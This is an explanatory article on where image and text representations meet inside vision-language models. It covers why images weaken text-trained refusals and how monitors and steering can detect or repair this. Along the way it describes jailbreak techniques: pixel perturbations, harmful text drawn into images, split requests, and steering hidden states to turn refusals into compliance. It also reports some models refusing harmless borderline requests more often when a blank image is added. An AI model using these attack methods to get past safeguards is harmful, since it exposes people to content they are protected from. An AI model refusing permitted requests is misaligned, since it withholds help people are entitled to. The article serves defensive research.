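# Reading and changing the internal representations of multimodal models as a defence

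## Where do images and words meet inside a multimodal model?

A multimodal model is a neural network that processes more than one kind of input together, such as text, images, sound or video. The most common kind is the vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images, usually through a separate network that turns each image into vectors (ordered lists of numbers). Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. Attackers look for jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse, and they can use images as well as text to do this.

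A developer can defend a model by filtering its inputs or outputs, or by working on the vectors in between. Some defences read the model's internal vectors and raise an alarm when they resemble those an attack produces. Others change the vectors while the model runs, to restore a refusal or cancel the effect of a tampered image. Both kinds depend on which vectors the model contains and at what point images and text begin to affect each other.

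### From a photograph to an answer

LLaVA is simple enough to follow step by step. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it by joining two existing networks, the image half of a model called CLIP and a language model called Vicuna. Suppose a user uploads an example from their paper, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a van, and asks what is unusual about it.

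The photograph goes first to the vision encoder. In the later version, LLaVA-1.5, the encoder divides an image 336 pixels square into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels square. It outputs one vector per patch, 576 in all, as *Imp* (2024) describes. Each vector holds 1,024 numbers. These vectors are the image's encoder embeddings, computed before the language model processes anything.

The language model cannot use the image vectors directly, because its own word vectors have a different length. In the configuration *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, a word vector holds 5,120 numbers, so a small network called the projector converts each image vector from 1,024 numbers to 5,120. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix $W$, which converted the encoder's output $Z$ into $H = W \cdot Z$. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer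 network and reported better results.

Meanwhile, the model splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. It joins the 576 image vectors and the question's vectors into one sequence. Researchers usually count the projector as a fusion layer, meaning a layer where modalities first come together, although it converts each patch without using the question. The image and the question first influence each other in the next step, inside the language model.

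The language model is a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, and its attention mechanism lets a position draw information from the positions before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. By the upper layers, the hidden states of the question's last words can combine information from the ironing board, the van and the word "unusual". The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

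Liu and colleagues first trained LLaVA's projector alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the projector and language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. They kept the encoder's weights fixed throughout, so LLaVA uses CLIP's encoder unchanged, including its faults. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) count this inheritance among the main weaknesses of such models, because an altered image that fools the source encoder can also mislead any model that uses it.

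### Paired encoders and the contrastive loss

CLIP itself has a simpler design. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-caption pairs. Each encoder outputs one vector for its whole input, and the two modalities meet only when these vectors are compared.

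The training is contrastive, meaning that it works by comparing right pairings with wrong ones. A batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions allows $N \times N$ pairings, of which only $N$ are correct. Let $x_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $y_j$ the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product is then their cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. The image-to-text half of the loss is

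$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The other half compares each caption with all the images, and CLIP minimises the average of the two. The temperature $\tau$ sets how heavily small differences in similarity count. CLIP learns it during training, and its final value was 1/100.

A batch of three, with invented similarities, shows what the formula rewards.

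| | "a dog on grass" | "a red bicycle" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | **0.30** | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Photo of a bicycle with a dog in its basket | 0.27 | **0.26** | 0.14 |
| Photo of soup | 0.14 | 0.16 | **0.29** |

The correct pairs lie on the diagonal. In the first row, the right caption leads by 0.12. Dividing by a temperature of 1/100 makes the lead 12, which the exponential turns into a factor of about 160,000, so this row adds almost nothing to the loss. In the second row, the wrong caption leads by 0.01. The fraction for the right caption falls to about 0.27, its negative logarithm is 1.31, and nearly all of the image-to-text loss comes from this photograph. Training will push the bicycle photo toward its own caption and away from the dog's.

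The winning similarities are low because the loss rewards a correct ranking and does not require an image and its caption to be close in any absolute sense. Adding the same amount to every number in a row leaves the fraction unchanged, since the extra factor cancels between the top and bottom.

*ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby et al., 2023) extended the method to six modalities: images (with video), text, audio, depth, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. Its training paired each of the other modalities only with images or video, but the representations of audio and text still became aligned with each other. On a collection of environmental sounds, ImageBind picked the right text label for 66.9% of recordings without having trained on any audio-text pairs, compared with 2.75% for random guessing.

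### Cross-attention and early fusion

A pair of contrastive encoders can classify and retrieve but cannot write an answer. To address this limitation, *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) joins a vision encoder to a language model without putting image vectors into the token sequence. A component called the Perceiver Resampler condenses the encoder's output to 64 vectors per image or video. New cross-attention layers, inserted between the language model's existing layers, let each text position draw on those vectors. Image information is therefore added to the hidden states of the text at several depths.

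A gate multiplies each new layer's output by $\tanh(\alpha)$. The number $\alpha$ starts at zero, so at the beginning of training the model behaves exactly like the original text-only one, and the image's influence grows as $\alpha$ moves away from zero. The weights of the original language model never change. Unlike LLaVA, this design in principle gives a defender a definite place where the image's contribution is separate from everything else and can be measured or turned down.

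The fourth design has no separate vision encoder. Chameleon, a model from Meta, converts images into tokens of the same kind as text tokens. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Chameleon, describes a learned tokenizer that turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens. Each token is one of 8,192 possible codes, which share a vocabulary of 65,536 entries with the text. One network then learns to predict the next token, whether text or image. Other early-fusion models don't use codes. They cut the image into patches, pass the raw pixels of each patch through one linear layer and mix the results with the text tokens. *More Than Seeing* (2026) calls this arrangement native multimodal pre-training.

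| Design | Example | Where picture and text first affect each other | Vectors within a defender's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired encoders | CLIP, ImageBind | In a comparison after both encoders have finished | One output vector per input |
| Encoder plus projector | LLaVA | In the first attention layer of the language model | Encoder embeddings, projected image vectors, hidden states |
| Cross-attention | Flamingo | In extra layers between those of the language model | Encoder embeddings, 64 condensed vectors, hidden states before and after each extra layer |
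| Early fusion | Chameleon | In the first layer of the single network | Hidden states, plus the image codes where a tokenizer makes them |

Papers use the terms "early fusion" and "late fusion" inconsistently. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, classify LLaVA as late fusion. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classifies it as early fusion because image and text vectors join before the language model starts. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses "early" and "late" to describe when images first appear in training.

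The confusion extends to current models. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) cites Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini as evidence of a shift toward early fusion. Yet An and colleagues describe both Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 as sending images through a vision encoder, and they call encoder-based fusion the dominant approach to image understanding. The label "natively multimodal" seems to be a better guide to a model's training schedule than to whether it has an encoder for a defender to inspect, so the architecture itself is worth checking where the developer has published it.

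Vision encoders may not stay dominant, and a defence that relies on their embeddings cannot work on a model without one. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models and found that, when all components are trained from scratch, designs with and without a vision encoder perform about equally for the same amount of computation. The encoder-free models had a slight edge at small sizes and were more efficient to train. The largest models in the study had about 4 billion active parameters, far fewer than the biggest systems in use, but the result removes one reason to think developers must keep the encoder.

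### Two spaces with one name

Papers on all four designs speak of a "shared embedding space", and they do not all mean the same thing.

In CLIP and ImageBind, images and words meet in the output space of the encoders. Each input has one vector there, and training directly shapes the distances between vectors. An image scores higher with caption A than with caption B because the loss rewarded that ordering. Average cosine similarity is therefore a meaningful measure of how well a set of pairs is aligned, and Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) define alignment this way in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*.

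In LLaVA or Chameleon, images and words meet in the hidden-state space of a language model. Image tokens and text tokens have vectors of equal length there, and the same layers process both. But each input has one vector per token at every layer, and no term in the loss compares a picture with a sentence. The first stage of LLaVA's training, which Liu and colleagues describe as aligning image features with word embeddings, rewards correct captions. Any projection that lets the language model write the caption will do, whether or not the vector for an image patch showing a dog is near the vector for the word "dog".

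LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but does not quite inherit the first kind of space from it. CLIP produces its comparison vector in a final linear step that condenses the image to a single vector. LLaVA takes the grid of patch vectors from around the encoder's last layer, before that step. LLaVA therefore doesn't compute the cosine similarity between an image and a text, and a defender who wants to use it as a check has to run the rest of CLIP separately, including the text encoder.

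### The modality gap

Even in the contrastive space, images and texts do not mix. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, plotted CLIP's vectors for 5,000 photographs and their captions and found two separate clusters, one of images and one of texts. They named the separation the modality gap and defined it as the difference between the two centres:

$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

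For CLIP, the length of this difference is 0.82. This is large, because all the vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1, where two points can be at most 2 apart. CLIP can still match pictures to captions because, as the table of similarities showed, only the ranking matters. Every caption is across the gap from the picture, but the correct one is closer than the others.

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. An untrained network's outputs lie in a narrow cone of directions, and two encoders with different random starting weights produce different cones. Contrastive training then keeps the cones apart. To separate these effects, they trained two CLIP models from scratch. The first started with a gap of 1.19 and ended with 1.30. Before training the second, they aligned its text vectors with its image vectors, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. When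 they fine-tuned the released CLIP at a higher temperature, the gap shrank or closed, which suggests that the low temperature of 1/100 helps maintain it.

Other papers explain the gap differently. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remains even in an idealised setting without the factors that earlier work had blamed, and proposes renaming it the "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes from the literature, including insufficient training and captions that carry less information than their images. Nobody seriously disputes the geometry, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes image and text vectors as occupying distinct regions while being comparable by cosine similarity.

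It is less clear whether the gap is a defect. When Liang and colleagues widened it from 0.82 to 0.97, CLIP gave offensive labels to photographs of faces less often, and accuracy fell by 0.0008. Attempts to narrow the gap after training have sometimes lowered performance on other tasks, according to *Decipher the Modality Gap*. These measurements concern the outputs of contrastive encoders, not the hidden states of a language model, so the claim that a similar separation inside VLMs weakens their refusals needs separate evidence.

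### Reading vectors and changing them

A monitor is a defence that reads representations and outputs a score or an alarm without changing the model's computation. Many monitors rely on a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. The simplest kind takes a hidden state $h$ and computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. A score near 1 might mean that the request is harmful. The developer picks the threshold at which the monitor flags an input, which also determines the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that are flagged. Probes originated outside security, and Radford and colleagues used linear ones to measure how much useful information CLIP's image vectors contain.

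Steering changes hidden states while the model runs, without changing the weights. The usual form adds a vector, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction the defender associates with a behaviour such as refusal and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Another form removes the component of $h$ along $v$, $h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$, where $v$ has length 1. Every later layer works from the altered vector, so a mistaken steering vector alters the answer itself, unlike a monitor's false alarm, which the developer can review or ignore.

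A defence can act at three points as LLaVA processes an image. It can monitor the image vectors that the encoder outputs, and clean or replace them before they reach the projector. It can do the same to the converted vectors between the projector and the language model. It can also probe or steer hidden states from the language model's first attention layer onward, where the vectors first reflect the picture and the question in combination.

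### What the attacks look like, and how researchers score them

The first kind of attack adds a small perturbation to an image. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the pixels that produces the output they want, and limits its size, $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, so that a person would find it hard or impossible to notice. An attacker with access to the model's weights can compute which way to move each pixel. Other attackers can query the model repeatedly, or prepare the image on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. Some perturbations target only the encoder. Zhang and colleagues, for example, moved the embeddings of images and sounds close to those of texts they chose.

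An attacker can write a harmful request or instruction into the image, without using any mathematics, and leave the typed prompt innocuous. This works because vision encoders can recognise text, which Radford and colleagues list among the skills that CLIP learned from its captions.

In a split request, neither the image nor the text is harmful alone. For example, the picture shows an object and the text asks how to make "the thing in the image". Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, describe an earlier text-only version, in which an attacker cuts a forbidden request into pieces that each pass a filter and has the model reassemble them. The multimodal version is hard to detect at the encoder because the harmful meaning exists only once the language model has combined the image and the text. A perturbation or drawn text may leave a trace in the image vectors, but an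 ordinary photograph of an ordinary object gives an encoder defence nothing to detect.

Research on these attacks focuses mainly on visual input. Of the 65 attack and vulnerability studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio.

Work on defences very often uses two test sets, MM-SafetyBench and HADES. MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful questions with matching images. It moves the dangerous phrase from each question into the image, as a generated illustration, lettering, or both, and the remaining text refers to the image. HADES is both an attack method and the set of harmful instructions and images its developers produced with it. Like MM-SafetyBench, it puts the harmful keyword into the image as lettering, then adds a generated picture that an automatic loop has made progressively more harmful. Its strongest form also adds a perturbation. MM-SafetyBench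 contains no optimised perturbations, so a good result on it does not show how well a defence copes with them.

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack inputs that produce a response judged harmful. Chen and colleagues list it alongside other measures, such as a toxicity score for the output and the number of queries an attack needs. To judge responses, researchers have used human raters, a second language model with written criteria, trained classifiers, and simple searches for phrases like "I'm sorry". A phrase search counts a rambling, useless reply as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, but a stricter judge would not. The same model under the same attack can therefore receive quite different rates depending on the judge, and a fall from 60% to 10% is informative only if the judge stayed the same.

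## Why does an image weaken safety training done on text?

Developers build most VLMs by attaching a vision encoder to a language model that has already been trained on text to refuse harmful requests. If the resulting model still refuses typed requests but complies when an image accompanies them, the safety training has survived in the weights, but something about the image stops it from taking effect. Defences that repair hidden states depend on the training having survived, because they can only restore refusals the model can still produce.

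### The same request, with and without a picture

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested the premise on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and on ShareGPT4V, a similar model that also uses Vicuna as its language model. Their main test set, VLSafe, contains 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. They ran every question with its picture, with a blank image, with a noisy version of the picture, with a caption instead of the picture, and on its own. The table gives the share of answers that a separate language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged unsafe.

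| Model | Picture | Blank image | Noisy picture | Caption | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.53% | 56.87% | 57.21% | 5.52% | 1.91% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.80% | 38.51% | 32.88% | 1.25% | 0.68% |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.09% | 52.36% | 55.29% | 5.32% | 4.13% |

A blank image weakens safety training about as much as a real one, and slightly more in the 13B model, so the picture's content can't be the main cause here. A caption carries much of the same content but does little harm, which means the problem comes from presenting the content as an image rather than as text.

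The last column also counts against a simpler explanation, that training on images makes the language model forget its safety training. After training on images, the same model gives safe answers to about 98% of the questions when no image is present.

Blank images also raised attack success rates in other tests, but by different amounts. In *VLM-GUARD* (2025), a blank image raised the rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 15% to 34% on 100 harmful instructions. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report a rise of 28 percentage points for the same model on HADES in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. The effect was smaller when Liu and colleagues paired 330 jailbreak prompts collected online with ordinary photographs, which raised the 7B model's unsafe answers from 12.73% to 21.52%.

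Adding an image sometimes doesn't make attacks more successful. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench and found an average attack success rate of 49.2% for text and 45.4% for generated pictures. Only pictures with lettering raised the average, to 69.3%. Results also varied by topic. With generated pictures, success on questions about illegal activity rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while success on malware fell from 59.6% to 18.8%. Because the dangerous phrase is moved into the picture, a model that can't identify what the picture depicts may lack the information it needs to comply. Zou and colleagues also scored responses with a phrase search, which adds noise to the results.

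### A shift in the hidden states

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the top layer's hidden state at the last input token, which the model uses to compute the first word of its answer. To compare these vectors, each thousands of numbers long, they plotted them in two dimensions using principal component analysis. The first axis is the direction along which the vectors vary most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation.

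On these maps, inputs with images formed one group and text-only inputs another, in all three models and on both test sets, most clearly on VLSafe. The image group included inputs with blank images, and the text-only group included questions with captions. The unsafe answers also divide by whether the input included an image.

Liu and colleagues infer that an image causes a representation shift. For a text $x$ and an image $I$, the shift is the difference between two hidden states of the same model:

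$$\Delta h = h(x, I) - h(x)$$

One hypothesis is that developers train the vision and language parts separately, so the two produce vectors in different regions. The language model learned to refuse in the region that text occupies, and an image moves the hidden state out of that region.

The maps are weak evidence that the shift causes the model to refuse less. An image adds hundreds of tokens to the input, so we would expect the hidden states to move anyway. Principal component analysis also shows the largest differences, which may not be the ones that control refusal. CMRM, a steering method by the same team, provides better evidence because subtracting an estimate of the shift restores most of the refusals.

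### Closing the gap during training

If distance from the text region is the problem, models with a wider modality gap should be less safe, and narrowing the gap should help. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*. The gap they measured lies inside the language model, unlike the distance between the centres of CLIP's output clusters. Their measure, the modality integration rate, adds up the separation between image and text tokens over all $K$ layers:

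$$\text{MIR} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{FID}\big(\omega(\alpha_k f_k^v),\ \omega(\alpha_k f_k^t)\big)$$

Here $f_k^v$ and $f_k^t$ are the image and text vectors at layer $k$. The factor $\alpha_k$ rescales them so that text vectors have an average length of 1, and $\omega$ drops outliers. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of vectors by their centres and spread. A higher MIR means a wider gap between the image and text vectors.

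The study compared each model's MIR, which measures the gap between image and text representations, with its share of unsafe answers to 750 harmful HADES prompts, each paired with a related picture from the web. The correlation was 0.71 for the gap in the finished models and 0.78 for the gap after pretraining, the stage in which only the projector is trained. The gaps at the two stages correlated at 0.93, so the study concludes that the gap arises in pretraining and persists.

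These correlations come from very few models. Yang and colleagues say they used five but name only four: two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4. With five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and neither 0.71 nor 0.78 does. The models also differ in training data and design, either of which could affect the gap and the safety of the answers separately.

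The training experiment is more informative. Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the pretraining loss, the average squared distance between every image token and every text token of the same example:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\|f_a^v - f_b^t\|_2^2$$

In ordinary LLaVA, image vectors are more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors are from each other. ReGap uses a penalty to make the projector place image vectors closer to word vectors before the language model's first layer. The table compares unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without ReGap, and from Vicuna-7B on text alone.

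| Test | Text only | Image, ordinary pretraining | Image, ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, pictures from the web | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| HADES, generated pictures | 26.1% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| HADES, optimised perturbations | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 2.6% | 31.4% | 29.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench, lettering | 2.6% | 30.4% | 25.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
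| FigStep, requests written as images | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Average | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% |

This was an intervention, so it shows that adding the penalty caused the model to give fewer unsafe answers. It doesn't establish that the narrower gap was the reason, since the penalty also changes the image vectors in other ways. When Yang and colleagues applied the penalty at the first three layers or at the last layer instead, unsafe answers on the generated HADES pictures rose slightly, to about 70%.

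In LLaVA, ReGap removed 5.6 of the 38 points that separate image inputs from text, or about 15%, and it did almost nothing when the picture combined an image with the harmful request written as text. It worked better on ShareGPT4V, where the average fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, and on MiniGPT-4, where it fell from 54.4% to 30.1% on HADES alone. The gap probably contributes to the problem, but in LLaVA most of the problem remains after the penalty has narrowed the gap.

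### Does the image hide the harm?

A shift in the model's hidden states could stop refusals in two ways. It might erase the difference between harmful and harmless requests, leaving nothing to trigger a refusal. Or the difference might remain but no longer lead to a refusal. Researchers call the first a failure to perceive harm, and they test for it by checking whether a probe can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones by their hidden states.

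Zou and colleagues argue that the cause is a failure of perception. They built pairs of inputs with the same text prompt, one with an image and the other with a caption of that image. They trained a linear probe at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. On captioned inputs, the probes reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. Probes trained and tested on the image versions reached only about 65%, where chance is 50%.

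When Zou and colleagues applied the text-trained probes to image inputs, the probes labelled about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. To see whether this mislabelling was related to the model's answers, the researchers measured how closely the shift an image caused in the hidden states aligned with the direction from the average unsafe text input to the average safe one. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for attacks that succeeded and below 0.2 for those that failed. Blank images also moved hidden states toward the safe side.

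On this account, an image makes the later layers represent a dangerous request similarly to a safe one, so the model responds as if the request were safe. Wei and colleagues attribute the same view to *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) and try to refute it.

### Recognised but not refused

One objection to the evidence for perception failure is that much of it comes from implicitly harmful inputs, in which the text is innocuous and the image supplies the harm. For example, "Demonstrate how to hack into personal devices" becomes "Demonstrate how to perform this activity", with a picture of hacking. If the model complies, the cause may be the new wording rather than the image. Fraud and economic harm are also harder to depict than a bomb, so the model may not have understood the picture.

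Zou and colleagues used the same prompt with captions and with images, so the complaint about wording applies less to their probes than to comparisons of attack success. The complaint about unclear pictures applies to both, although a VLM wrote the captions from the same pictures. If the captions named the harm, the model could identify it in the pictures when asked to describe them, even if its hidden state showed little sign of the harm just before it answered the prompt.

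Wei and colleagues kept the harmful request in the text and added an image. They collected 7,290 of these inputs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, and 3,000 harmless inputs from LLaVA's training data. They sorted the harmful inputs by whether the model refused or complied, then compared hidden states in LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

At layer 19 of LLaVA, the first principal component separated harmless inputs from all the harmful ones, and the second separated the harmful inputs the model refused from the jailbreaks it answered. Linear probes distinguished these three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. If perception failure explained the jailbreaks, they should have sat among the harmless inputs, since the model answers both, but they formed a separate group.

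Another argument comes from the jailbreak answers, a substantial share of which contained safety warnings. One answer gave six steps for breaking into a device and ended with a reminder that hacking is illegal.

Both findings are weaker than they look. The harmless and harmful inputs came from different datasets, and a probe can learn differences of style or topic unrelated to danger. Because the harmful words were in the prompt, the probe may also have been detecting vocabulary. To find warnings, Wei and colleagues searched for a list of phrases that includes "illegal" and "unethical" but also "please note that" and "it's important to note", which appear in ordinary answers too. A warning at the end of an answer may also be a reaction to the harmful text the model has just written, so it is weak evidence of what the model had detected when it failed to refuse.

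There is also some evidence that blurring occurs even when the text is explicit. *VLM-GUARD* plots LLaVA's representations of harmful and harmless questions whose meaning is entirely in the text. The two groups were largely distinct without an image but overlapped when a blank image was added. This is a two-dimensional plot from one model, and the groups may still be separable in the full space, where Wei and colleagues' probes worked. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that perception failure comes only from ambiguous images.

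### Pushing refusals into compliance, and back

Wei and colleagues went on to change the hidden states themselves, in both directions. They averaged the hidden states of 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals from HADES at each layer and took the direction from one average to the other:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}}{\|\mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

The part of an image's shift that lies along this direction is $s = \Delta h \cdot d$. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, $s$ was large for jailbreaks, smaller for refusals and near zero for harmless inputs. When HADES images were covered with varying amounts of noise, the clearer images produced a larger $s$ and more jailbreaks. This is consistent with the blank-image results on VLSafe, because even a harmless image can weaken safety training, and a relevant harmful one can weaken it more.

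In the first half of the experiment, they removed half, four-fifths or all of the component along $d$ wherever it exceeded a threshold, without changing the text, image or weights. As a control, they removed a component of equal size along a random direction.

| Share of the component removed | MM-SafetyBench attack success | HADES attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 84.9% |
| Half | 52.5% | 46.2% |
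| Four-fifths | 19.4% | 20.3% |
| All | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| Equal amount along a random direction | 81.7% | 84.2% |

For the second half, they took harmful inputs that the model had refused and pushed the hidden states toward the jailbreak average. A push half the size of the typical jailbreak shift turned 67.7% of the refusals into compliance. A full-sized push converted 79.9%, and a push 1.5 times that size converted 80.1%. Random pushes of the same size converted at most 1.6%.

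The experiment gives good evidence that movement along $d$ controls whether LLaVA-1.5-7B refuses, because the inputs stayed fixed, the effect grew with the size of the shift, and the random controls had almost no effect. However, it covers only one model and doesn't settle the dispute about perception. The shifted hidden state might still register as harmful, as Wei and colleagues hold, or the shift might make the request look safe to the model, as Zou and colleagues would expect. Wei and colleagues scored only the answers, which can't distinguish the two explanations. Doing so would require shifting the hidden state until the model complies with a request it had refused, then testing that state with a separate probe for harm.

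The two accounts may also apply to different inputs. A plainly harmful typed request gives the model a strong signal that may survive the shift. But if the harm depends on what a picture shows, the model first has to work out that the request is harmful, and the 65% accuracy of Zou and colleagues' probes suggests that LLaVA often fails to do so.

### What would be left for a monitor to read

If images erase the difference between harmful and harmless requests from a layer's hidden states, a better probe at that layer will not recover it, and the developer has to monitor something else, such as the encoder's output or a caption of the image. A probe trained only on text would do even worse, missing about 70% of unsafe image requests on Zou and colleagues' figures.

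The defender is in a much better position if the model recognizes a harmful request but fails to refuse it. The hidden state still represents the request as harmful, so a monitor can raise an alarm even as the model starts to comply. The monitor might even detect that the model is about to comply, since the hidden states for jailbreaks and refusals lie in different regions.

The best evidence for this, however, comes from requests with the harm written out in the text. An ordinary text filter could also catch those, so an internal monitor would be most useful against split requests, which a text filter can't catch. For implicitly harmful inputs, Wei and colleagues report that position along $d$ separates jailbreaks from refusals well, with a score above 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But that comparison includes only harmful inputs. A monitor also has to distinguish harmful inputs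 from harmless ones, and Zou and colleagues' probes did this badly.

### Newer models can move the other way

Nearly all of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023, and closely related models. In their appendix, Wei and colleagues test three generations of Qwen, a more recent family of open models, with explicitly harmful text and pictures that combine a generated scene with lettering.

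| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% | 81.4% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9% | 20.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1% | 17.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4% | 6.0% | 7.0% |

Attack success has fallen considerably, but the table has no text-only figures, so it can't show whether images still make these models less safe.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide part of the missing comparison in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, which tests four commercial and seven open models. They attached the same blank image to every request and changed nothing else. They measured how often the models completed harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones that sound dangerous.

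| Model | Harmful requests completed, without → with blank image | Borderline requests refused, without → with blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% → 0% | 12% → 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6% → 1% | 12% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 5% | 11% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% → 13% | 16% → 13% |
| Pixtral-12B | 48% → 81% | 4% → 2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5% → 2% | 48% → 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% → 7% | 38% → 37% |

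Pixtral behaves like LLaVA, and LLaVA-1.5-7B became 39 points less safe in the same study. Three of the four commercial models instead gave fewer harmful answers and refused more, although the fall in harmful answers from GPT-4o mini was not statistically significant. The last two open models in the table did not change significantly on either measure.

In the Qwen family, a blank image made no detectable difference to harmful compliance in any of three generations, and the confidence intervals exclude a rise of more than about 9 points. Qwen3-VL-8B completed only 2% of harmful requests without an image, but a low starting rate doesn't rule out a large rise, since LLaVA-1.5-7B started from a similar figure on VLSafe and went above 50%. The blank-image effect that Liu and colleagues found therefore seems to be absent from these Qwen models. Tests with a blank image can't show whether a harmful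 picture with lettering still weakens them.

Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter with harmless users. In three separate runs, adding a blank image raised its refusals of borderline requests by 28 to 32 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues ran the model on their own hardware with no filter around it, so the behaviour comes from the model. The longer input doesn't explain the increase, because padding the text with filler to match the largest image's token count left refusals at the baseline of 54%, while the image raised them to 86%.

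Zhang and colleagues studied only outputs, so their results can't show which of the two accounts of perception is right, but they make it harder to explain everything by distance. A modality gap measures how far image inputs lie from text inputs. Because a distance has no sign, it doesn't explain why one model refuses less and another refuses more. A shift along a direction can go either way, which fits the approach that Zou and colleagues and Wei and colleagues share. Later safety training on images might have reversed the shift in some models, but checking this in a commercial model requires access to its hidden states. A correction built to undo LLaVA's shift has no obvious use in a model that already refuses too much when it receives an image.

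Liu and colleagues hypothesise that the effect comes from parts that developers trained separately. If so, it should be smaller in models trained on all modalities from the start. The two Gemini models come closest to this in the table, since *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* cites Gemini as an example of the move toward early fusion. With a blank image, one refused more and the other barely changed, so neither became less safe, which fits the hypothesis. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini didn't become less safe either, and the developers of all these models may have added safety training on images, so the result can't be credited to joint training. A fair test would compare two open models with the same safety training, one trained jointly and one assembled from separate parts.

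## Can a defence detect or repair a manipulated input at the encoder?

A blank image weakened LLaVA's refusals even though nobody had tampered with it. Other attacks alter a photograph or recording so that the encoder encodes it incorrectly, and the error is present before the language model starts. A defender can look for signs of tampering in the encoder's output, or clean the input and encode it again.

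### One vector, many systems

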